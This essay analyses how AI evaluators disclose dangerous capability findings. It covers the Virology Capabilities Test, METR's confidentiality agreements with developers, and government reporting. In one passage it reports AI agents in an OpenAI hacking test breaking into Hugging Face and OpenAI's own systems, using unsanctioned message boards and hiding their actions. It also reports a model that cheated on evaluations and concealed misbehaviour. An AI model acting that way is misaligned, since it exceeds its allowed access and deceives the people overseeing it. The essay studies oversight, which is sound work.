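| Grok's sexualised images | Yes, the images were already public | High once governments threatened suspensions | Yes, by restricting the feature, though the first block had gaps | Untested, because nobody made a threat |
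| A jailbreak that defeats a biology filter | Limited by terms of service, and by an NDA in OpenAI's program | Moderate, since the developer has promised that the filter works | Often, until someone finds the next one | Weak for the working method, better for the fact that one exists |
| Expert knowledge of virology | Yes for an ordinary user, less under a contract | Uncertain | Only partial, unless the developer withdraws or retrains the model | Very weak for the answers, better for a test score |

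## The Virology Capabilities Test: publishing a result and withholding the details

In April 2025 SecureBio and three partners published results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well an AI model can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. The best model scored about twice as high as expert virologists. This is probably the clearest case so far of outsiders publishing a dangerous capability finding while withholding the details, including dangerous answers.

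### How the test works

SecureBio built the test with the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit), MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. A typical question describes a problem with growing a virus in a certain type of cell and asks for the most likely cause. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

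Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. They scored low partly because the multiple-choice version required them to select every correct answer from a list. The answer key also reflects what several virologists agreed on, and individual experts matched it less often than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio thinks the models did better because their training text contains the views of many specialists. So a model that scores twice as high as an expert isn't necessarily twice as good at virology.

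Newer models score higher still. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test, and later tested GPT-5.6 Sol for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Developers also run the test themselves, as in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Who or what took the test | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | The test's authors |
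| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | The test's authors |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | The test's authors |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | The test's authors |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | xAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

Differences of a few points mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, reversing their order.

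### What each layer would give an attacker

SecureBio and its partners removed much of the danger when they wrote the test. They chose virology methods that could be used for good or harm, but left out a small amount of material they judged too hazardous. SecureBio says scientists use all the remaining techniques every day for beneficial research.

An attacker learns little from an announcement that AI models give good laboratory advice, because anyone can find that out by asking a model. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* points out that public models had overtaken experts many months before the test could confirm it. The first to beat the median expert, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was released in February 2024. The announcement could still encourage someone who had given up. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-authored the test, said that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed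 because the people involved lacked expertise.

An attacker could use the test's scores to choose a model, though the best models now score so close together that the choice hardly matters. Scores for safeguards are more sensitive. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. An attacker could use that comparison to pick a product, but OpenAI's customers and regulators would need it too.

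The full set of questions isn't public. Together with the answer key, it would be a guide to fixing failed virology experiments, and it covers problems that even experts find hard. Any one question would give away much less.

Besides safety, another reason to withhold questions is to keep the scores meaningful. Once a test is on the web, developers may train new models on it, deliberately or not. For this reason, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding a large part of any test set.

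Publishing the models' own answers adds little to the danger while a public model answers these questions freely. It does more harm if the developer responds well and adds a filter, because the published answers remain available after the model stops giving them.

Evaluators can publish redacted outputs. GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help with a protein-design task but then named suitable tools. SecureBio quoted one of these refusals but replaced the names of the tools and the purpose of the task with bracketed descriptions. Readers can see how the refusal failed without learning which tools the model named.

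### What the developers did

Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (TIME) that the researchers sent their results to the major AI labs months before publication. This resembles coordinated disclosure, but there is no sign that they set a deadline or offered to keep quiet in return for a fix.

xAI's response is the easiest to trace. In a draft risk framework from February 2025, two months before the paper came out, xAI (2025) listed the test among those it might use and gave 15% as an example of a limit. That was lower than the experts' average and less than half the best model's score at the time. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within such limits. Chow describes the framework as a response to the results. They probably explain why the test appears in it, but the framework also covers hacking and dishonest models,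 so xAI must have had other reasons for writing it.

In the August version, xAI (2025) kept the test on its list but removed the 15% threshold. It would now release a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test that SecureBio had helped build. SecureBio also helped xAI decide which topics its filters should block.

This was arguably a better rule, because it measured what the public could get from Grok and let the model keep knowledge that scientists need. But it relied on an internal test, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether xAI met it. When Grok 4.20 scored 54% in April 2026, xAI said it had added input filters in response to its capability results. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June has no numerical limit for biological risk and doesn't name the Virology Capabilities Test. Over 16 months, xAI introduced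 real safeguards but removed the numbers that outsiders could have held it to.

OpenAI told TIME that it had added new biological safeguards to o3 and o4-mini, which it had released the week before. It said the safeguards had caught 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand hours of testers trying to get past them. OpenAI must have built the safeguards before the paper and the press coverage appeared, although it may have had the researchers' private results by then.

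Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) cited the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to explain the safeguards and didn't mention the test. It did name advice on troubleshooting laboratory work, the skill the test measures, as a risk. The results may have influenced OpenAI's thinking, but its policy already required safeguards for models at the "High" level of biological capability, and the company expected its models to reach that level soon.

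Anthropic had been publishing its models' scores on the test before the paper appeared, but according to Chow it proposed no specific safeguards in response. The next month it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, saying that because results on its evaluations were improving, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Those evaluations probably included the virology test.

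Anthropic still uses the experts' score of 22.1% as its threshold for notable capability on the test, and its recent models score far higher. Anthropic treats these models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it applies filters and access controls.

Google declined to comment to TIME. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* later found almost no information about safeguards in a Google DeepMind report, which didn't even specify that the company used classifiers to block dangerous answers. Google seems to have faced no visible consequences for saying so little. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complained to TIME that the most virtuous companies spend time and money on this work while others don't have to.

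The timing suggests that the press coverage had little effect on what the developers did. The private results probably had some effect on xAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic acted mostly because of their own policies. The test mattered to those policies mainly as a measurement, because a developer that has promised safeguards above a certain capability level needs a way to tell when a model has reached it. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that all the frontier labs have cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks.

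This gives SecureBio influence, but a developer can take it away. xAI stopped naming the virology test, and Anthropic plans to drop another SecureBio test, on evading the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA. Anthropic doubts that a high score shows the designs would work biologically, which may be a good reason to drop the test, but it makes that decision alone.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, came closest to setting a deadline when he told TIME it would be reckless if companies didn't have good safeguards within six months. Project Zero still has something to publish when its deadlines pass, but Hendrycks and his colleagues had already published the scores, and most of what they had left was material they wouldn't want to release. An evaluator in this position can still publish scores for each new model, which keeps up some pressure but doesn't punish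 a developer for ignoring earlier scores.

### The dilemma of proof and hazard

Evaluators who find a dangerous capability face a dilemma about how much evidence to publish:

1. A finding puts pressure on a developer only if customers, officials or the public believe it.
2. To check it, they need the questions, prompts and answers behind it.
3. The same material would help an attacker.
4. A responsible evaluator won't publish material that gives attackers substantial help.
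5. So the evaluator has to publish a claim that outsiders can't check and the developer can dismiss.

The third premise is only partly true of the virology test, because the researchers left out the most hazardous material. As a result, the test covers ordinary laboratory methods and gives only indirect evidence about weapons. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how such scores translate into real-world risk. Publishing all 322 questions wouldn't answer it, and laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues are better suited to doing so.

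The dilemma is worse for more direct findings. SecureBio also tested whether a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its trained refusals could find ways to evade DNA checks. On most attempts, the model found a known way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio added that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker, but did not name the method or the program in its summary. Readers of the summary have to trust SecureBio that the method works and is inconvenient.

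Partial disclosure helps somewhat. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that missing details make most biological evaluations impossible to interpret, but that tests with published example questions are easier to interpret. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers publish one example question from each test, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Readers can judge from an example whether the questions are sensible, but not whether the evaluator marked the answers correctly.

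A few trusted reviewers could check a finding on behalf of everyone who needs to believe it, contrary to the second premise's assumption that each person must check it personally. The Canadian guidance suggests giving the public some detail, governments and other trusted bodies more sensitive detail, and the developer the full findings.

METR has shown that a reviewer can see secret material and still disagree in public. It read non-public documents for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

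Such a review depends on the developer giving outsiders access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* shows how much less outsiders can do with public evidence alone. Its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But they noted that only three experts had judged the model's help with chemical weapons, and they couldn't be sure that the model had enough computing time in one of the automated tests to show its full ability. They found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic hadn't asked any third party to assess these risks before release.

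Access to the virology test's data is restricted. The major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, according to an Anthropic system card quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. A developer that can run the test on its own model can't easily claim that the score was made up.

Sharing evaluations also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio licenses them to several labs and so earns money from companies whose models it judges. The Canadian guidance advises evaluators to disclose such relationships. SecureBio says it kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published the poor refusal rate. Even so, an evaluator with few possible customers has a reason not to upset them.

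*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times per model. On the text-only virology questions, o3 again scored about twice as high as experts. Justen also co-wrote the virology test, so this was not a fully independent check.

xAI's and Anthropic's own results are better confirmation, since different teams got scores well above the experts' average on different models. Comparisons between such results need care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from yet another developer, uses only the text questions and gives 279 as the size of the full test instead of 322. Repetition also can't settle what a high score means, because a second team using the same questions would repeat any mistake in their design.

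### When the publicity helps the developer

Developers' confirmation of the scores would be even stronger evidence if it went against their own interests, but it isn't clear that a high score hurts them. A reader who learns that a model beats virologists at solving laboratory problems may worry about weapons, or may want to buy the model. After finishing the test, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether an AI that matched them would help their research. Almost all expected large gains in productivity, though none was using one yet.

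Developers often announce such abilities themselves. In June 2025 OpenAI told the press that its next models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). It later classed ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology without definitive proof. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's caution.

Hacking ability is easier to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It now offers vetted organisations a successor, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a perfect score on a test called ExploitBench. Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that the same model was the first to cross OpenAI's own "critical"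 threshold for cybersecurity risk.

The vendor's sum from software security treats L, the loss from publication, as positive. For a capability finding it has two parts:

L = D − G

where D is the damage from worried customers and officials, and G is the value of looking capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report of expert-level virology would cost a developer $10 million in lost contracts and new restrictions but bring in $12 million of business. L is then minus $2 million, and the developer would be glad if the evaluator carried out its threat.

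A developer's own announcement is a favorable case, because the company chooses the timing and can present its safeguards alongside the danger. An outsider's report could come at a worse time or contradict what the developer has said. But none of the developers in the virology case seems to have disputed its score, which is consistent with G being substantial.

Findings about safeguards should give evaluators more leverage, since a weak filter makes a developer look careless without making its model look more impressive. The 66% refusal rate that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.6 Sol is one such finding. OpenAI can also improve a filter without reducing the model's skill in biology, so the third condition, an available fix, is easier to meet.

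Even here, developers sometimes disclose their own failures first. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed such failures in a risk report partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problem. The company redacted another incident from that report, so it still controlled how much outsiders learned.

### A biological finding with a patch

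In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft Research and colleagues published a finding in Science much closer to a software vulnerability. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins. *AI can now create viruses from scratch* reported that Wittmann's team had shown AI tools could redesign known toxins to escape common versions of these checks.

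Private reporting was useful because the screening companies could update their software to catch more of the redesigned toxins before the public heard about the weakness. The published paper could then describe both the weakness and the fix. The researchers shared their data and methods in tiers, and gave the most sensitive material only to people who could show a legitimate need for it.

A case like this avoids much of the dilemma. The researchers didn't have to publish the sequences to convince the screening companies, which could check the claim against their own products. The companies also had no reason to welcome the news, since customers buy screening software to catch toxins.

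But the repair was made to the screening software, and the AI tools could still redesign toxins afterwards. An evaluator who reports that a general-purpose model is good at virology can't always find another company to patch the problem. The screening program that GPT-5.6 Sol got past may be fixable in the same way. But advice on why a virus won't grow doesn't pass through any screening program of that kind, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the developer's own filters.

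## METR's agreements with AI companies, 2025 to 2026

When SecureBio and its partners published their virology results, the public could already use the models they had tested. Evaluators who test a model before its release need the developer's permission, and to get it they usually give up some freedom to publish, the first of the four conditions. The best-documented case is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR has described its terms in some detail, and OpenAI has published parts of its contracts.

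### What OpenAI's contracts allow

The contract excerpts appear at the end of OpenAI's November 19, 2025 post, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. They seem to come from more than one kind of agreement, since some passages call the evaluator a "Supplier", another refers to a "Researcher", and the terms differ.

A supplier may use its work for research and academic publication, but not commercially. It can't reveal OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI agrees in writing first. It must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before "any publication or disclosure".

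Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. An evaluator's score on its own test is therefore OpenAI's confidential information until the model is released. A statement that the model can do something dangerous also seems to be confidential, even if it gives no details. Someone who finds a software flaw can usually announce that it exists without giving details, but an evaluator who announced a dangerous capability this way before the model's release would probably break the contract.

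Another passage makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator who signed it couldn't tell the public what it had agreed to. OpenAI therefore helped outsiders by publishing the excerpts.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts themselves put no limit on its reasons for refusing approval.

Once OpenAI releases a model, evaluators can say more about it, but how much more depends on their contract. For suppliers, the rule depends on whether the model is public on the proposed date of publication. If a supplier secretly tests a model in July and OpenAI releases it in August, results published after the release don't count as results from an unreleased model. But the supplier still needs written approval to publish, and one passage of the contract treats all of its work as confidential without mentioning release. Researchers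 get better terms, because they can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the version that OpenAI released.

That last requirement is a problem for dangerous capability findings. According to OpenAI, organisations working on biology and hacking tested its models both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards shows most clearly what a model can do, but OpenAI doesn't normally release it, so the results stay confidential after the launch. An evaluator can repeat the tests on the public version, under the same usage policies as any customer, but refusals and filters may hide the ability.

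Timing is a bigger problem, because an evaluator that thinks a model is too dangerous to release needs to say so before the release, when nearly everything it knows is confidential. By the time it can speak more freely, the developer has already decided whether to release the model.

In one of the excerpts, confidentiality expires two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets. Project Zero, by comparison, gives vendors 90 days. Under the two-year clause, something an evaluator learned about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 could stay secret until November 2027, and METR was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2026. A developer is unlikely to worry much about a threat to publish a finding about a model that few people still use.

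### METR's notes on its OpenAI reports

METR attached a note on independence to its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max note, METR said that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR said the same in the GPT-5.6 Sol note.

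METR and OpenAI had an "informal understanding" that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It can freely publish the parts of an evaluation that depend only on what is now public. But METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

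So OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, and METR had only informal protection against misuse of that right. In describing the review, METR mentions confidentiality and intellectual property, and OpenAI adds factual accuracy. Checking facts is useful, but a developer could easily call an unwelcome interpretation of a test result inaccurate.

What OpenAI removed from the GPT-5 report seems fairly minor. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed three kinds of material in an online discussion:

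- further details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1, six days before publication

He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist may be the most important of the three. In it, METR asks a developer about things METR can't test from outside, such as whether training gave the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published summaries of OpenAI's answers. It said that the summaries were accurate and that it had assumed the answers were true without verifying them. The exact wording of such answers matters, because "we know of no evidence" is a much weaker assurance than "we checked and found none". Readers who see only a summary have to trust METR to have noticed the difference.

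Some of METR's conclusions also depend on information that readers can't see. In the same report, METR extrapolated that by April 2026 OpenAI's models might be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours, with a 50% success rate. It used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind that limit, and METR said this made it more confident. If the same information had instead convinced METR that the risk was high, OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing that conclusion.

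There is some evidence that OpenAI used its powers sparingly. It approved a report in which METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR also wrote that its main measurement for the model was unreliable, because the result ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI would probably have objected to these statements if it had wanted only flattering reports.

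But all three reports were reassuring about the most serious risks. METR judged that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and modest improvements on them, were unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing. It also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself. The reports therefore don't show how OpenAI would have treated a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to release. If OpenAI blocked such a finding, the public might not hear about it.

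### A report that companies could not veto

METR got better terms for a pilot exercise that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The exercise led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

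METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, stating that this was only a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they offered.

A company could still keep its secrets, but it could no longer use them as grounds for blocking METR's conclusions, as the earlier agreements had allowed. The exercise also wasn't tied to the launch of any particular model, so METR could discuss risks from models that the public might never get to use.

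The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a specific note in the text.

Companies could also leave silently, for any reason, before approving the disclosure of any of their information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. The four named companies all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. This is a serious gap if the aim is to pressure the worst performer, which has the most reason to leave.

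According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), when METR works with an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename. This is sensible protection against leaks, but it is another reason outsiders might not notice if a planned evaluation never appeared, since few people would know enough to ask why.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the pilot. It was one reason METR offered the silent exit and didn't contest more redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

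Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is normal editing. Avoiding comparisons is a larger concession, because a comparison is one of the few ways a report can drive away a company's customers. A statement that agents at all four companies might be able to start small unauthorised operations is mildly embarrassing for the whole industry, but a ranking would give the lowest-ranked company a much stronger reason to improve.

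### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of that access alongside their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

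They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and originally planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for six days in all. They published on August 26.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which dated back to May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

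The investigators could address seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the last question, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR had published its own list of questions for investigations of this kind on July 28, the day before the agreement. Three topics from that list were missing:

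- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was also out of scope. Outside findings on these subjects would probably have put the most pressure on OpenAI to change something.

An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could read its actions and reasoning, but they couldn't query it to see how it behaved in new situations. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data, but they could request more of it, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

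OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement at the front of the public report, nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the text notes an omission.

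Wijk and colleagues also edited their report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. METR had said that OpenAI's reviews of its earlier reports led to no changes in tone, so OpenAI seems to have influenced the wording more this time. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive claims, and many of the edits may have been improvements, but outsiders can't compare the drafts.

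| | METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company approval of the public report | Required | Not required | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| What METR could publish anyway | Parts that depended only on public information | Its own assessment, without unapproved non-public details | The general scope and terms |
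| Effect of company comments, according to METR | No change to conclusions or tone | Minor edits for accuracy and added information | Edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
| Main weakness | OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions | A company could leave silently | OpenAI chose the dates and agreed only to certain questions |

The right to describe the terms may have been more useful than it looks. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. In their first draft they raised questions about the data, and in their second they noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each draft, and on the last visit it gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

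This resembles a small, successful threat of publication. The investigators could probably have told the public that OpenAI had given them only part of the evidence, which would have made the inquiry look weak. OpenAI could fix that by handing over more transcripts. The statement would not have helped attackers, so OpenAI had little reason to doubt that the investigators would make it. OpenAI may also have wanted a better answer, and Wijk and colleagues describe the company as forthcoming. Either way, an evaluator who can't publish a dangerous finding may still be able to complain publicly about limited access.

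Anthropic later agreed to more generous terms for an investigation of its own incidents, in which a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet during hacking tests. Anthropic said that METR would have eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. METR would be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. METR may have used the published limits of its earlier agreement with OpenAI to ask for more, though the two companies may also just have different attitudes to outside investigators.

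### What an evaluator loses by publishing

Project Zero doesn't need Microsoft's permission to look for flaws in Windows, so it can publish what it finds against Microsoft's wishes and still test the next version. An evaluator who publishes against an AI developer's wishes may not get early access to the developer's next model.

Earlier, the loss of future access was part of H, the harm that a finder weighs against B, the benefit of publishing. For an evaluator it can be the largest part, so it helps to separate it. Let V be the value of the future work that depends on the developer's cooperation, and q the chance that publishing ends that cooperation. The evaluator publishes when

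B > H + q × V

Suppose an evaluator expects to produce two reports a year with one developer over the next five years, and values each at one unit of public benefit. V is then 10. If publishing a forbidden finding has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, the expected loss is five units, plus any harm from the finding itself and any lawsuit. An evaluator that thinks the finding is worth three ordinary reports will keep quiet, even if it cares only about the public. These figures are invented, but the developer can make a similar estimate and conclude that the evaluator is unlikely to defy it.

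When Project Zero enforces a deadline, other vendors learn to patch in time. A reputation for publishing is much less useful to an evaluator that needs developers to grant it access, because other developers learn not to let it in if it breaks a confidentiality agreement.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The three done without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR could also test released models from OpenAI and Anthropic without the companies' involvement, but it would lose access to their internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and the staff who can answer questions.

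METR has admitted twice that this dependence affects what it does. The first admission is in its account of the Frontier Risk Report. In the second, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware while working on the Hugging Face report that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. These admissions are believable because they make METR's own work look weaker.

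A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true in general, but developers also benefit from outside evaluation. For example, OpenAI needed people to believe its account of what happened at Hugging Face, and refusing all outside scrutiny would have made that harder.

Developers have also tolerated some public criticism. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, and advised readers to use METR's original review, which covered the version it first received.

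Anthropic didn't cut METR off. In addition to the agreement on the hacking tests, METR published reviews in October and November of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. This suggests that q is low for criticism within an agreed process, particularly when the evaluator accepts the developer's main conclusion. It is much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond if an evaluator published a dangerous capability finding that the developer had refused to approve.

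### Payment and free access

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators money, free use of its models, or both. It says that this compensation never depends on the results and that some evaluators decline it. It argues that organisations need stable funding to do this work well. That is reasonable, but the compensation creates much the same conflict of interest as SecureBio's licensing, even if none of it depends on a favourable result.

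METR refuses payment for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, but it can't accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

But METR does accept free use of developers' models. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth in six days, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for three people to get through. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

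METR could probably have afforded the $400,000, but it would have had more trouble buying the other things OpenAI provided. These included a version of the model without its hacking filters and a usage limit that rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process). By refusing payment, METR avoids worrying about its income, but it still needs access that only the developer can give.

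### Whether the work is independent

Critics of the Hugging Face report objected to the word "independent" in its title. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to a short list of questions and kept the power to redact. It could also decline to invite METR back after the next incident. The critics thought this gave OpenAI the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the scrutiny. Some thought the investigators had done well in the circumstances and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

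One suggestion was that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that important events fell outside the dates they could examine. A public withdrawal would have embarrassed OpenAI without helping attackers, so it is a more believable threat than publishing secrets. But the public would not have learned most of what it now knows about how the agents behaved, and the investigators would have had to judge whether OpenAI was likely to offer better terms. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, METR had given the companies the right to leave without anyone knowing. An evaluator would have more leverage if it had the right to leave and say why.

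METR responds that reviewing reports for confidential information is reasonable because it lets developers share technical details without worrying that they will spread. It also says the public shouldn't treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", and it described the Frontier Risk Report pilot in similar terms. Sato likewise defended the review of the GPT-5 report as reasonable for a public document that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

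This is a good answer to the charge that METR misleads people, at least those who read its notes, but a weaker one to the charge that OpenAI gets more credit than it should. OpenAI's post with the contract excerpts calls for "independent, trusted third party assessments" and cites METR's GPT-5 report as an example of published work. Many people will see that description without seeing METR's footnote.

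The critics and METR also agree more than they appear to. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by someone who had just spent months on a project to inform the public about risks at several AI companies, complained that evaluators like METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. Developers could instead have to justify each redaction. METR has moved a little in that direction by stating whether redactions affected its conclusions, but developers still have the final say over their own secrets.

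Two experts quoted by Common Dreams were concerned that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could bring in evaluators like METR without the companies' consent.

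## Reporting a dangerous capability to a government

An evaluator that reports a dangerous capability to a government can hand over the prompts and answers it could never publish. Officials can check the finding themselves, and attackers learn nothing unless the report leaks. That removes much of the dilemma SecureBio and its partners faced over evidence from the virology test. But a report pressures the developer only if the officials who receive it can do something the developer wants to avoid.

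### What each recipient can do

The table compares the powers of the five likeliest recipients in late 2026.

| Recipient | Takes reports from outside evaluators | Can demand information | Can fine a developer | Can restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Informally | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Informally | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No | No |
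| EU AI Office | Yes, through a confidential reporting tool | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
| California, under SB 53 | Yes, for "critical safety incidents" | Yes, through the Attorney General's subpoenas | Up to $1 million per violation | Not under SB 53, but a court could under other laws |
| New York, under the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027 | Yes, for "critical safety incidents" | Developers must file certain reports, and the state can require more | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only for failing to file a disclosure statement |

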